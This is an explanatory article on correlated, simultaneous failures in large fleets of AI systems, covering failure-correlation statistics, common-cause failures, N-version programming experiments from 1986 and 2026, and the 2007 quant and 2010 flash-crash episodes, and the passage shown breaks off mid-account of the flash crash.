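# Simultaneous Failures in Large Fleets of AI Systems

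## What simultaneous fleet failure is

Simultaneous fleet failure is the failure of a large share of a group of AI systems within a period too short for repair or replacement. A fleet is many AI systems in use at once that share a model, software, a supplier or an operator. One company's robotaxis form a fleet, and so do the customer-service programs that hundreds of firms build on the same language model. Such systems can work well for months and then fail within the same few minutes. Waymo's robotaxis did so in December 2025, when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights, as Jacobs described in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

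Engineers knew this problem from nuclear plants and data centres before AI. It matters more as fleets grow because the usual defence against breakdown is to run many units, so that working ones can take over from broken ones. This assumes that most units will still be working.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 systems, and each system is out of order in 1% of hours. In the independent fleet, systems fail for separate reasons, and about ten are down at any time. In the synchronised fleet, all 1,000 systems fail together in one hour out of a hundred and work the rest of the time. Both fleets average ten failed systems, but a few dozen spares would keep the independent fleet at full strength, while no number of identical spares would help the synchronised one.

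The difference lies in the correlation between failures. Let N be the number of systems, p the probability that a given system is down, and r the correlation between any two systems: 0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number failing is then

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the same expression in slightly different form and mention storage computer failures and loan defaults as areas that need it. Each system contributes p(1 − p), and each ordered pair of systems contributes p(1 − p)r. A fleet of 1,000 contains 999,000 such pairs, so their total contribution can exceed the individual contributions even when the correlation r is small.

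For N = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the mean is 10 whatever the value of r, and the part before the bracket is 9.9. At r = 0, the standard deviation is the square root of 9.9, about 3. At r = 0.1, the bracket is 100.9, so the variance is about 999 and the standard deviation is about 32.

Calculating how often bad hours occur requires a full distribution, not just a variance. The table's middle row uses the beta-binomial, a common choice in which the failure probability varies from hour to hour.

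| Correlation r | Mean number failing | Standard deviation | Hours with no failure | Hours with 100 or more failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | about 1 in 23,000 | practically never |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | about 65 in 100 | about 1 in 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 99 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

At r = 0.1 the fleet looks better than the independent one in most hours, since usually nothing at all is broken.

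Adding systems does not fix this. As N grows, the standard deviation of the failing share approaches the square root of p(1 − p)r. For these numbers, that is about 3% of the fleet, whether it has ten thousand members or ten million. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalent result for AI trading agents in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and then measure it. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and true value. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010, about half that.

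*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, looks at the worst cases instead of the variance. It considers agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, and assumes that all of them are exposed to one rare shock. Suppose the shock occurs in 1% of episodes and causes a loss of 100 per agent. The expected loss from it is 1 per agent, but the average loss over the worst 5% of episodes is 20 per agent, however many agents join. The shock does not average out in a large fleet as the agents' separate losses do. This is a theorem about an assumed model, whose parameters the economists call illustrative, so it does not estimate how large such shocks are in practice.

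### Common causes and cascades

Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would by chance. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) distinguishes two ways they can arise. A common cause failure results directly from a single event or root cause. In a fleet, this may be a condition, defect or service that directly makes several systems fail. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. The two kinds of failure can combine when a cascade disables a component that many others rely on.

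ISO also uses the term "common mode failure" for several elements failing in the same manner. In its example, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors are wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, the system does not detect the error. Comparing answers from several copies of one AI model can miss errors for the same reason.

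Usage varies outside this standard. A *Technical Note* on defining common-cause failures, in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found no standard definition. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, adds that the items concerned "would otherwise be considered independent of one another". That clause matters for AI because buyers who choose different products may not know that they run on the same model.

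Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives, is often the common cause of failures in AI fleets. If a sales-forecasting model was trained on data from ten ordinary years, a border closing overnight would cause such a shift. Drift is distribution shift that develops gradually, such as when customers age and their tastes change.

### Four routes to simultaneous failure

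A fleet can fail all at once when a new condition exposes a weakness that every copy shares. For example, if every delivery robot of one make mistook fresh snow for a wall, they would all stop on the first snowy morning. Ordinary software has long failed this way. *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes servers that ran out of file descriptors, the limited handles a program needs to open files and connections. Every server ran the same software with the same limit, and the load balancer spread the work evenly, so when one server ran out, the others often did too.

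In AI, the shared part is often a foundation model, a large general model on which many applications are built. Few organisations can afford to make one, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) infers that many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, with correlated faults and security holes. This is a monoculture, in which many users rely on the same system or on systems so alike that they share weaknesses. Buying from different developers may not fully avoid this. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points to overlapping training data and similar training methods across models, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

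A fleet can also fail all at once when it loses a shared service. If two thousand pharmacies send their questions to one model in one data centre, a power failure there can cut them all off even if the model has no defect. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) names reliance on a small number of AI providers as a possible source of systemic risk, especially where firms cannot switch quickly to another. Losing a less visible service, such as the directory that translates internet names into addresses, can do the same harm.

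A faulty update introduces a defect into systems that were working. For example, a company might install new braking software on all its warehouse vehicles at midnight and find five minutes later that none of them can move. The same risk applies to anything an operator does to every machine at once. AWS engineers used to run even harmless-looking commands, such as a search through log files, on all servers in parallel, but came to see this practice as a risk in itself.

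Finally, systems can react to one another. Suppose one shop's pricing agent halves its prices by mistake, and its competitors' agents match the cut within seconds. The competitors' agents need not be defective, since each does what its owner wanted. The Bank of England also worries that trading systems with similar positions could respond to market stress in the same way and amplify it.

Reactions of this kind can have a threshold, which helps explain why a fleet that has had many small failures can suddenly have a large one. Nagaraj and Lee model a fault that starts in one agent of a randomly connected fleet. Let β be the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the chance that the fault crosses any one connection. If β is below 1, the fault reaches only a few agents, however large the fleet. If β is above 1, the fault can spread to a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−βS).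 With ten connections per agent, a 9% chance of transmission gives β = 0.9, so the incident stays small. A 15% chance gives β = 1.5, and a fault that doesn't die out early reaches about 58% of the fleet.

According to the same economists, the effect of a shared shock doubles if each agent adds half of its peers' average behaviour to its own. Without a shared shock, imitation of constant strength raises the average level of harm in a large fleet but does not cause rare disasters. Imitation can cause them if agents copy one another more under stress than in calm conditions.

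The four routes have close parallels in older engineering. *Item C-13*, a safety concern listed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers identical components in nearly identical conditions, sensors shared by control and protection systems, domino effects, and several failures from a single fault.

### Sudden failure and gradual decline

AI systems also get worse slowly, and most routine supervision is designed for slow decline. Suppose a fraud detector misses an extra half per cent of frauds each month as criminals change their methods. Its owner has several months to notice, by comparing new data with old or predictions with outcomes, and to retrain the model. If a condition arrives overnight, the owner does not have that time, and the first evidence of trouble may be the failure itself.

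A steady loss of quality shows up in a monthly average, but a sudden, brief failure may barely change it. If a whole fleet stops for one hour in a 30-day month, average availability falls by only 0.14 percentage points. A reader who sees only the average cannot distinguish that hour from many trivial faults spread across the month, although the two are very different events for a hospital or a city.

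When some systems fail, the others have to take over their work. Suppose 1,000 systems normally run at 80% of capacity. The fleet can lose 200 of them and still do all its work. If it loses 300, the remaining 700 have enough work for 800 at full capacity, so queues grow and the overload may cause further failures. A separate backup can also be overloaded. In the AWS article, an Amazon engineer describes how his home internet failed and he switched to his mobile phone, but the mobile network was slowing down because his neighbours had done the same.

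Brooker (2023) gives a formula for the limit of redundancy. If each of N machines is available a fraction A of the time and any one is enough to run the system, the system is available 1 − (1 − A)^N of the time. Three machines at 99% give 99.9999%. If all N machines are in one data centre that is available a fraction D of the time, the system's availability becomes D × [1 − (1 − A)^N]. When D is 99.9%, the system's availability cannot exceed 99.9%, however many machines it has.

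Simultaneous failures can also overwhelm repair staff. Ten technicians who each need half an hour per system can restore 20 systems an hour, which is more than the ten or so that fail hourly in the independent fleet if each fault lasts an hour. If the whole fleet stops at once, the same technicians need 50 hours to restore it. Because the systems are identical, one central fix may sometimes restore them all, but only if someone finds the cause and can still reach the machines.

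### Why a good record says little about a new condition

Suppose a fleet has run for 10,000 hours, nearly 14 months, without a fleet-wide failure. If the true chance of one were 3 in 10,000 per hour, there would be only a 5% chance of getting through those hours without a failure, so the operator can reasonably conclude that the true chance is lower. This conclusion holds only for conditions like those the fleet has already run in. If it never snowed in those 14 months, the record contains no information about how likely a fleet-wide failure is in snow.

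The size of a fleet makes it easy to overlook how little experience it has with conditions its systems share. A thousand cars driving at the same time for ten hours accumulate 10,000 hours of experience with pedestrians, potholes and careless drivers, but only ten hours with whatever affects all of them at once, such as the weather, the mobile network or the current software version. By the variance formula, a thousand systems with r = 0.1 provide about as much information on the failure rate as ten independent ones.

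Safety engineers have long doubted how much they can prove from operating experience, even about individual accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, builds on earlier work, including Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper on the "infeasibility" of quantifying the reliability of life-critical software.

Recovery procedures have the same gap in their record. Large computer systems lose single machines all the time, so ordinary operation continuously tests the code that handles those losses, as Brooker (2019) observes. But the code for losing half the machines at once may never have run in a real failure.

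In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, every order that the language models placed under neutral news commentary pushed the price towards the asset's true value. When the researchers gave all the agents commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only language models trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The test was severe, since the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and each condition had only three runs, but no amount of trading under neutral commentary would have revealed the weakness.

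### What does not count

A simultaneous failure, in the sense used here, does not include unrelated faults that happen on the same day, even if their total is unusually high. The independent fleet will occasionally have 18 systems down instead of ten by chance alone. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls a group of failures a common-cause event only if they share a single cause, a coupling mechanism connects that cause to each component, and the failures fall within a set period. For the NRC, two components are enough, and hidden deficiencies that would have caused a failure on demand also count, whereas a simultaneous fleet failure requires a large share of the fleet to actually fail.

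The time limit excludes some failures that clearly have a common cause. The AWS article describes a house where the plastic brackets on every kitchen cabinet broke within three months, after more than a year of use. The failures were correlated, but the owner had days between them to buy new brackets.

Wide reporting does not turn one failure into many either. If a single robotaxi blocks an ambulance and two hundred newspapers carry the story, only one robotaxi has failed. The incident may still expose a weakness that every other car in the fleet has. In that case, the operator has learned of the weakness while the other cars are still running.

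## The assumption of independent failure, tested in 1986 and 2026

Brooker's formula for redundant machines holds only if the machines fail independently. Suppose a cooling system needs just one of its two pumps, and each pump fails to start on one demand in a thousand. If the pumps fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million, and engineers could make the system as reliable as they liked by adding pumps. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, called such results "little more than mathematical curiosities", because failures are rarely or never completely independent.

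The assumption is most accurate when parts wear out, since two bearings corrode at their own pace. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, attributes the success of redundant hardware to this kind of failure, and warns that it does not immediately follow that redundancy will work for software. Programs do not wear out. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, they fail because of design mistakes, and a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it again until someone corrects the mistake. An identical copy given the same input will fail too.

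### The beta-factor model

Even pumps have things in common, such as a room that can flood or a maintenance crew that fits the wrong seal to both. Nuclear safety analysts allow for this with the beta-factor model. It divides the failures of each channel, meaning each of the duplicated components, into two parts: a fraction b that strikes all channels at once, and the rest, which strike one channel alone. If p is the chance that a channel fails on demand, the chance that two channels both fail is

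b p + [(1 − b) p]²

With p = 0.001 and b = 0.05, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is just under 1 in a million. The total is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the common part, so adding more channels of the same kind hardly helps. The chance that all of them fail cannot drop below b p, however many there are.

A value of 0.05 is mild compared with those in hardware research from 1981, cited by Littlewood, which claimed to have data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. That research considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail up to 18 times in a thousand demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit fell to 5.

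The model also assumes that b stays the same when engineers improve the components. If better maintenance halves p, the model predicts that joint failures halve too. But the improvement may mostly remove faults that affect single channels, in which case b rises as p falls. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

### Writing the same program several times

Copying a program copies its mistakes, so the natural alternative is to write it more than once. Chen and Avizienis described this method, called N-version programming, in a 1978 paper. N teams each write the program from the same specification without talking to one another. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the answer that most of them give. With three versions, the output is still correct if only one is wrong.

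By the mid-1980s engineers were using pairs of programs in this way. Two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed. Airbus went on to use diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help them catch mistakes in the requirements.

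Avizienis hoped that several versions of a program, built without the usual verification and validation testing, could be combined into a highly reliable system, perhaps at lower cost. Someone else suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Both ideas depended on the versions failing on different inputs, an assumption Avizienis called the method's "fundamental conjecture".

### The experiment of 1986

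Earlier trials had either assumed independence or not been designed to test it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program, and obtained 27 versions.

The program takes simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It bases the decision on fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students could consult any reference work but could not discuss the project with one another. They had fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of 200, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

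Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. Each input represented an unusual event, and they estimated that a million of these would correspond to about twenty years of real use.

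The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of inputs.

Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the measured failure rates of the versions. If the versions fail independently, the chance P₀ that none fails on a given input is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), and the chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of the terms P₀ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, which gives about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

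Three or more versions failed together on 704 of those inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of inputs with three or more failures would have been less than one in the whole experiment.

Versions from both universities contained the same faults, so a shared classroom does not explain the overlap. One version from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times. If they had failed independently at their separate rates, they would have failed together about twice. The participant with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

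Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Typing slips tended to appear in only one version, such as a wrong array index that caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were more often misunderstandings. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and more than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. They found no ambiguity in the specification to blame. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

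### The dispute that followed

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow diversity. They believed that a rigorous form of the method would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own study at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare among six programs written in six languages.

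In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that it was wrong to count identical faults, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no test of whether failures coincided. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, so the programmers had little freedom to write different programs.

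This account comes from one side of a dispute, but it includes a result that doesn't depend on who reports it. A NASA-led team that included Kelly collected 20 versions from four universities by a method close to UCLA's, ran them on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the assumption of independent failure. None of the experiments used professional programmers throughout, so the critics could still hope for better results from industry. Knight and Leveson thought professionals might do worse, since students' errors are perhaps more random.

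The same reply contains the best early evidence for voting. Among the 1986 programs, a single version failed on average 700 times in a million, and a group of three with majority voting failed 40 times. In the NASA experiment, voting cut failures from 6,000 in a million to 200. These are large gains, although independent failures would have brought the 1986 figure down to about one in a million. Knight and Leveson objected to using voting to justify claims such as meeting the limit regulators set for airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they had never called the method useless.

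Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify the assumption of independent failure. To check that two versions fail together only once in a billion hours, someone would have to run them for billions of hours.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. Let q(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write to a specification which fail on input x. Now choose two programs at random, each without regard to the other. Both fail on input x with probability q(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the chance that both fail is

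E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

where E stands for the average. E[q] is the failure probability of a typical version, so (E[q])² is the value for independent failures. Var(q), the variance of q, measures how much harder some inputs are than others. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In all other cases two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

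For example, suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and that no program fails on the rest. A typical version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of inputs. In this example they both fail on 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, a hundred times as many. If one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too, rather than 0.5%. The correlation r from the variance formula for fleets is Var(q) / (p(1 − p)), where p = E[q], and is almost 0.5 here.

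The programmers in this example worked in complete isolation. Littlewood complained that the literature used "independent" both for how people develop programs and for how the programs fail, as if the first guaranteed the second.

Rare failures do not make versions independent either. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs in which a typical version fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. An engineer would need five versions to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen under their model.

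Voting can do harm on inputs where more than half of all programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Eckhardt and Lee thought such inputs highly unlikely. They proved that voting is on average at least as good as relying on one version if no input causes more than half the population to fail.

Hughes developed a similar model for hardware, apparently without knowing of theirs, with operating environments in place of inputs. If one of two pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, every pump fails in some environments and none fails in the others, so adding a second pump does not improve reliability.

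Copies of one program that receive the same input are an extreme case of this kind, but in practice copies often receive slightly different inputs, which can protect them. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The pair survived 82% of software failures because many of them depended on the exact state of one machine at one moment. How much small differences help depends on the fault. Ammann and Knight took inputs that had caused failures in the programs from the 1986 experiment, altered them slightly, and ran them again. The chance that the program failed again ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault.

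### When deliberate differences beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if an engineer forces the teams to work by different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs, qA(x) and qB(x), and the chance that both versions fail is

E[qA qB] = E[qA] E[qB] + Cov(qA, qB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. Suppose half of the programs written by method A fail on a particular 1% of inputs, and half of those written by method B fail on a different 1%. A pair with one program from each method never fails together, but if failures were independent, such pairs would fail together on an average of 0.0025% of inputs.

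In theory, then, deliberately diverse versions can fail together less often than independent ones would, and Littlewood extended this result to hardware. For certain systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller showed how best to divide the methods among the versions. For majority voting among three versions, they found no simple rule whose conditions could be checked in practice. An engineer also has to know that the methods have different weaknesses, and two teams with different tools may still get the same piece of geometry wrong.

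Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the covariance formula to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. He proposes dividing the measured rate at which flaws get past both by the rate that independence predicts. A ratio above 1 means that writer and checker share blind spots, and a ratio below 1 means that fewer flaws get past both than independence predicts. He treats it as a hypothesis, not yet fully measured, that one family of models shares such blind spots across writing, defending and testing software.

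### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming was used mainly in safety-critical engineering because writing N versions of a program cost roughly N times as much as writing one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made versions cheap enough that people have begun to experiment with many at once.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs by themselves. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 language models, and asked each combination for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never delivered the required program, five crashed at once and four gave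 a wrong answer. All six Cursor attempts passed, as did 13 of 15 from Claude Code, 11 of 15 from Codex, 8 of 15 from Gemini and 10 of 18 from OpenCode.

The 48 accepted versions then ran on one million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The excess was smaller than in 1986 but still amounted to 29 standard deviations.

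Using different programming languages did little to make the failures differ. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems helped only slightly. Among pairs where both versions failed at least once, the failures were identical in 34 of 52 pairs from the same system and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems. Codex stood out because none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

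Most of the trouble came from two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is very large, even though a much smaller circle, with the longest side as its diameter, contains them. These programs therefore reported that the points did not fit when they did.

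The specification for conditions 3 and 10 is ambiguous about whether a program should compare the angle between three points directly or compare the angle that completes the full turn. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the experiment used a comparison of limited precision, so the two methods gave different results in borderline cases.

Ron and colleagues attribute the coincident failures mainly to weaknesses in the specification. But their analysis gives more support to the difficulty of the problem than to ambiguity in the specification, because the most common mistake, the wrong circle, is a geometry error. In 1986, Knight and Leveson also traced shared faults to poor understanding of geometry and numerical analysis.

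### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues next formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and calculated how often a majority of each group would have failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for groups of three, and 11,844 groups had no failures.

| | 1986, student programmers | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
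| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Mean failures per million, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The coding agents wrote better programs on average than the students, but voting cut their mean failures only to about a third, compared with about a seventeenth in 1986. Much of that smaller improvement came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. That program accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-version mean, and the other 47 average only about 173. Voting removes most of its failures because the other two programs in a group are usually right where it is wrong. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs.

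That ceiling of 419 comes from a single block of shared failures. The published counts of pairs and groups imply that 16 versions failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, and that two more failed on all of those and on others. A group votes for the wrong answer on all 419 inputs if it contains at least two of these 18 versions, as about 31% of groups do. Otherwise, it votes for the right answer on those inputs. The failures of the students' programs more often overlapped only partly, which may be why voting removed more of them.

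Ron and his colleagues tested a single specification and generated one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so a second run would probably give different counts. The specification has been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data. The study covers only mistakes in the programs themselves, so it cannot show whether several versions would keep working during a network outage that affected all of them.

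Cheap versions may also be useful before a system goes into service. Ron and colleagues suggest using correlated failures to find places where a specification needs work. On the 419 inputs, 18 versions gave one kind of answer and the other 30 gave another. An engineer who compared all 48 would have seen the disagreement without a gold program, but would still have had to work out which group was right.

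## Trading programs that failed together, 2007 to 2010

The trading programs that failed together in August 2007 and May 2010 had different owners, who wrote them separately and kept the details secret, whereas the students of 1986 and the coding agents of 2026 all worked from one specification. The market connected the trading programs. When one sold, the price fell for all the others, and many of them, or the people who ran them, had rules for selling after a fall, so both episodes were largely cascades.

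Most of these programs followed fixed rules or statistical estimates. They were forerunners of today's AI systems, though nobody at the time would have called them agents.

### August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 used computers to choose investments based on patterns in past data. Most were "market-neutral" funds, which buy some shares and sell others short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the two sides are equal in value, a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on the fund's value.

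On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August these funds lost heavily, although the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose on both days. They lost more on Thursday and won much of it back on Friday. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) lists losses that newspapers reported. One of the main funds at Renaissance Technologies was down 8.7% for the month so far, a Highbridge fund 18%, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital about 20%. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would be almost impossible, so a faulty risk model is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

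Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or bank trading desk had lost money on mortgage-related investments in July and needed to raise cash or reduce risk. Shares were easy to sell, so it closed its share positions quickly. Its selling pushed down the shares it had owned, and its buying pushed up the shares it had sold short, so every fund with similar positions lost on both sides. Those funds then cut their own positions, by choice or because their lenders required it, which pushed prices further in the same directions.

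The funds ended up with similar positions without needing to copy one another, because their managers had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns in it. For example, shares that were cheap relative to earnings tended to do well. Many funds also used risk software from the same few suppliers.

### A simulated fund

Since no fund would open its books, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy over all US shares priced between $5 and $2,000. Each day it buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners. The share of money placed in stock i is

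−(1/N) (Rᵢ − Rₘ)

where N is the number of stocks, Rᵢ is yesterday's return on stock i and Rₘ is the average return on all of them. If a stock fell 3% on a day when the average stock rose 1%, the strategy buys it with a weight of 4% divided by N. It makes money when prices drift back towards the average.

Before trading costs, this strategy earned 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, as funds put more money into trading the same patterns. Funds typically made up for smaller profits by borrowing. By 2006, the strategy needed nearly eight dollars of positions for each dollar of capital to earn what it had earned with two in 1998. The simulation with borrowing therefore uses an 8 to 1 ratio of positions to capital.

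| August 2007 | Strategy without borrowing | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

A fund that followed the strategy at 8 to 1 leverage and kept its positions all week would have lost between 2% and 6%, depending on how it adjusted them from day to day. A fund that closed its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about a quarter of its money in three days. Careful managers cut risk after a large loss, but so many did it at once that they made the losses worse.

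The funds' history gave little warning. In August 1998, when Russia's debt default nearly brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the simulated strategy showed no comparable losses. Khandani and Lo concluded that the links between different kinds of fund had grown since then.

All of this is inference, and they describe their hypotheses as tentative. They never identified the first seller or its reasons. The best evidence for a forced sale is Friday's rebound, because a real change in the shares' value would not have reversed within a day. The losses were also worst among mid-sized companies, which funds of this type would be expected to trade most, because the smallest companies' shares are hard to sell in bulk and the largest companies' shares offered the strategy almost no profit.

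In a follow-up of the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data and placed the start earlier. Their simulations pointed to a brief sale on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They kept the forced sale as a cause and added a second, concluding that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August.

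### A loop with ten funds

It takes little to start such a loop. For example, suppose ten funds own the same share, which costs 100. The first fund sells its whole holding once the price has fallen by 2, the second once it has fallen by 3, and so on up to the tenth, which sells after a fall of 11. Each sale lowers the price by another 0.9. Something outside the group causes the first fall.

| First fall | Funds that sell | Total fall |
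|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 7.9 |
| 2.9 | 10 | 11.9 |

If the price first falls by s, it is down by s + 0.9k after k funds have sold. The next fund sells if the price is down by at least k + 2, which happens when s is at least 2 + 0.1k. As the first fall increases from 2.0 to 2.9, the total fall grows from 2.9 to 11.9.

The loop depends on the funds' limits and the market's depth. If the limits were 2 apart instead of 1, a first fall of 2.9 would make only one fund sell. If the limits stayed 1 apart but each sale moved the price by only 0.5, because more outside buyers were waiting, two funds would sell and the total fall would be 3.9. A real fund cannot calculate this because it does not know what the others hold or when they will sell.

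### 6 May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010, soon known as the flash crash, took minutes instead of days. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* is a joint report by the staff of the SEC, which regulates US share trading, and the CFTC, which regulates futures. The following sequence comes from an edited version of the report's summary that MarketWatch reprinted in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). All times are US Eastern.

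Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market. Much of the trading took place in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only electronically and was then worth about $50,000. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. That was more than all the standing buy orders combined. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts on an earlier occasion, when it mixed manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

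The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell 3% in those four minutes. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then bought and resold contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only 200 more than before.

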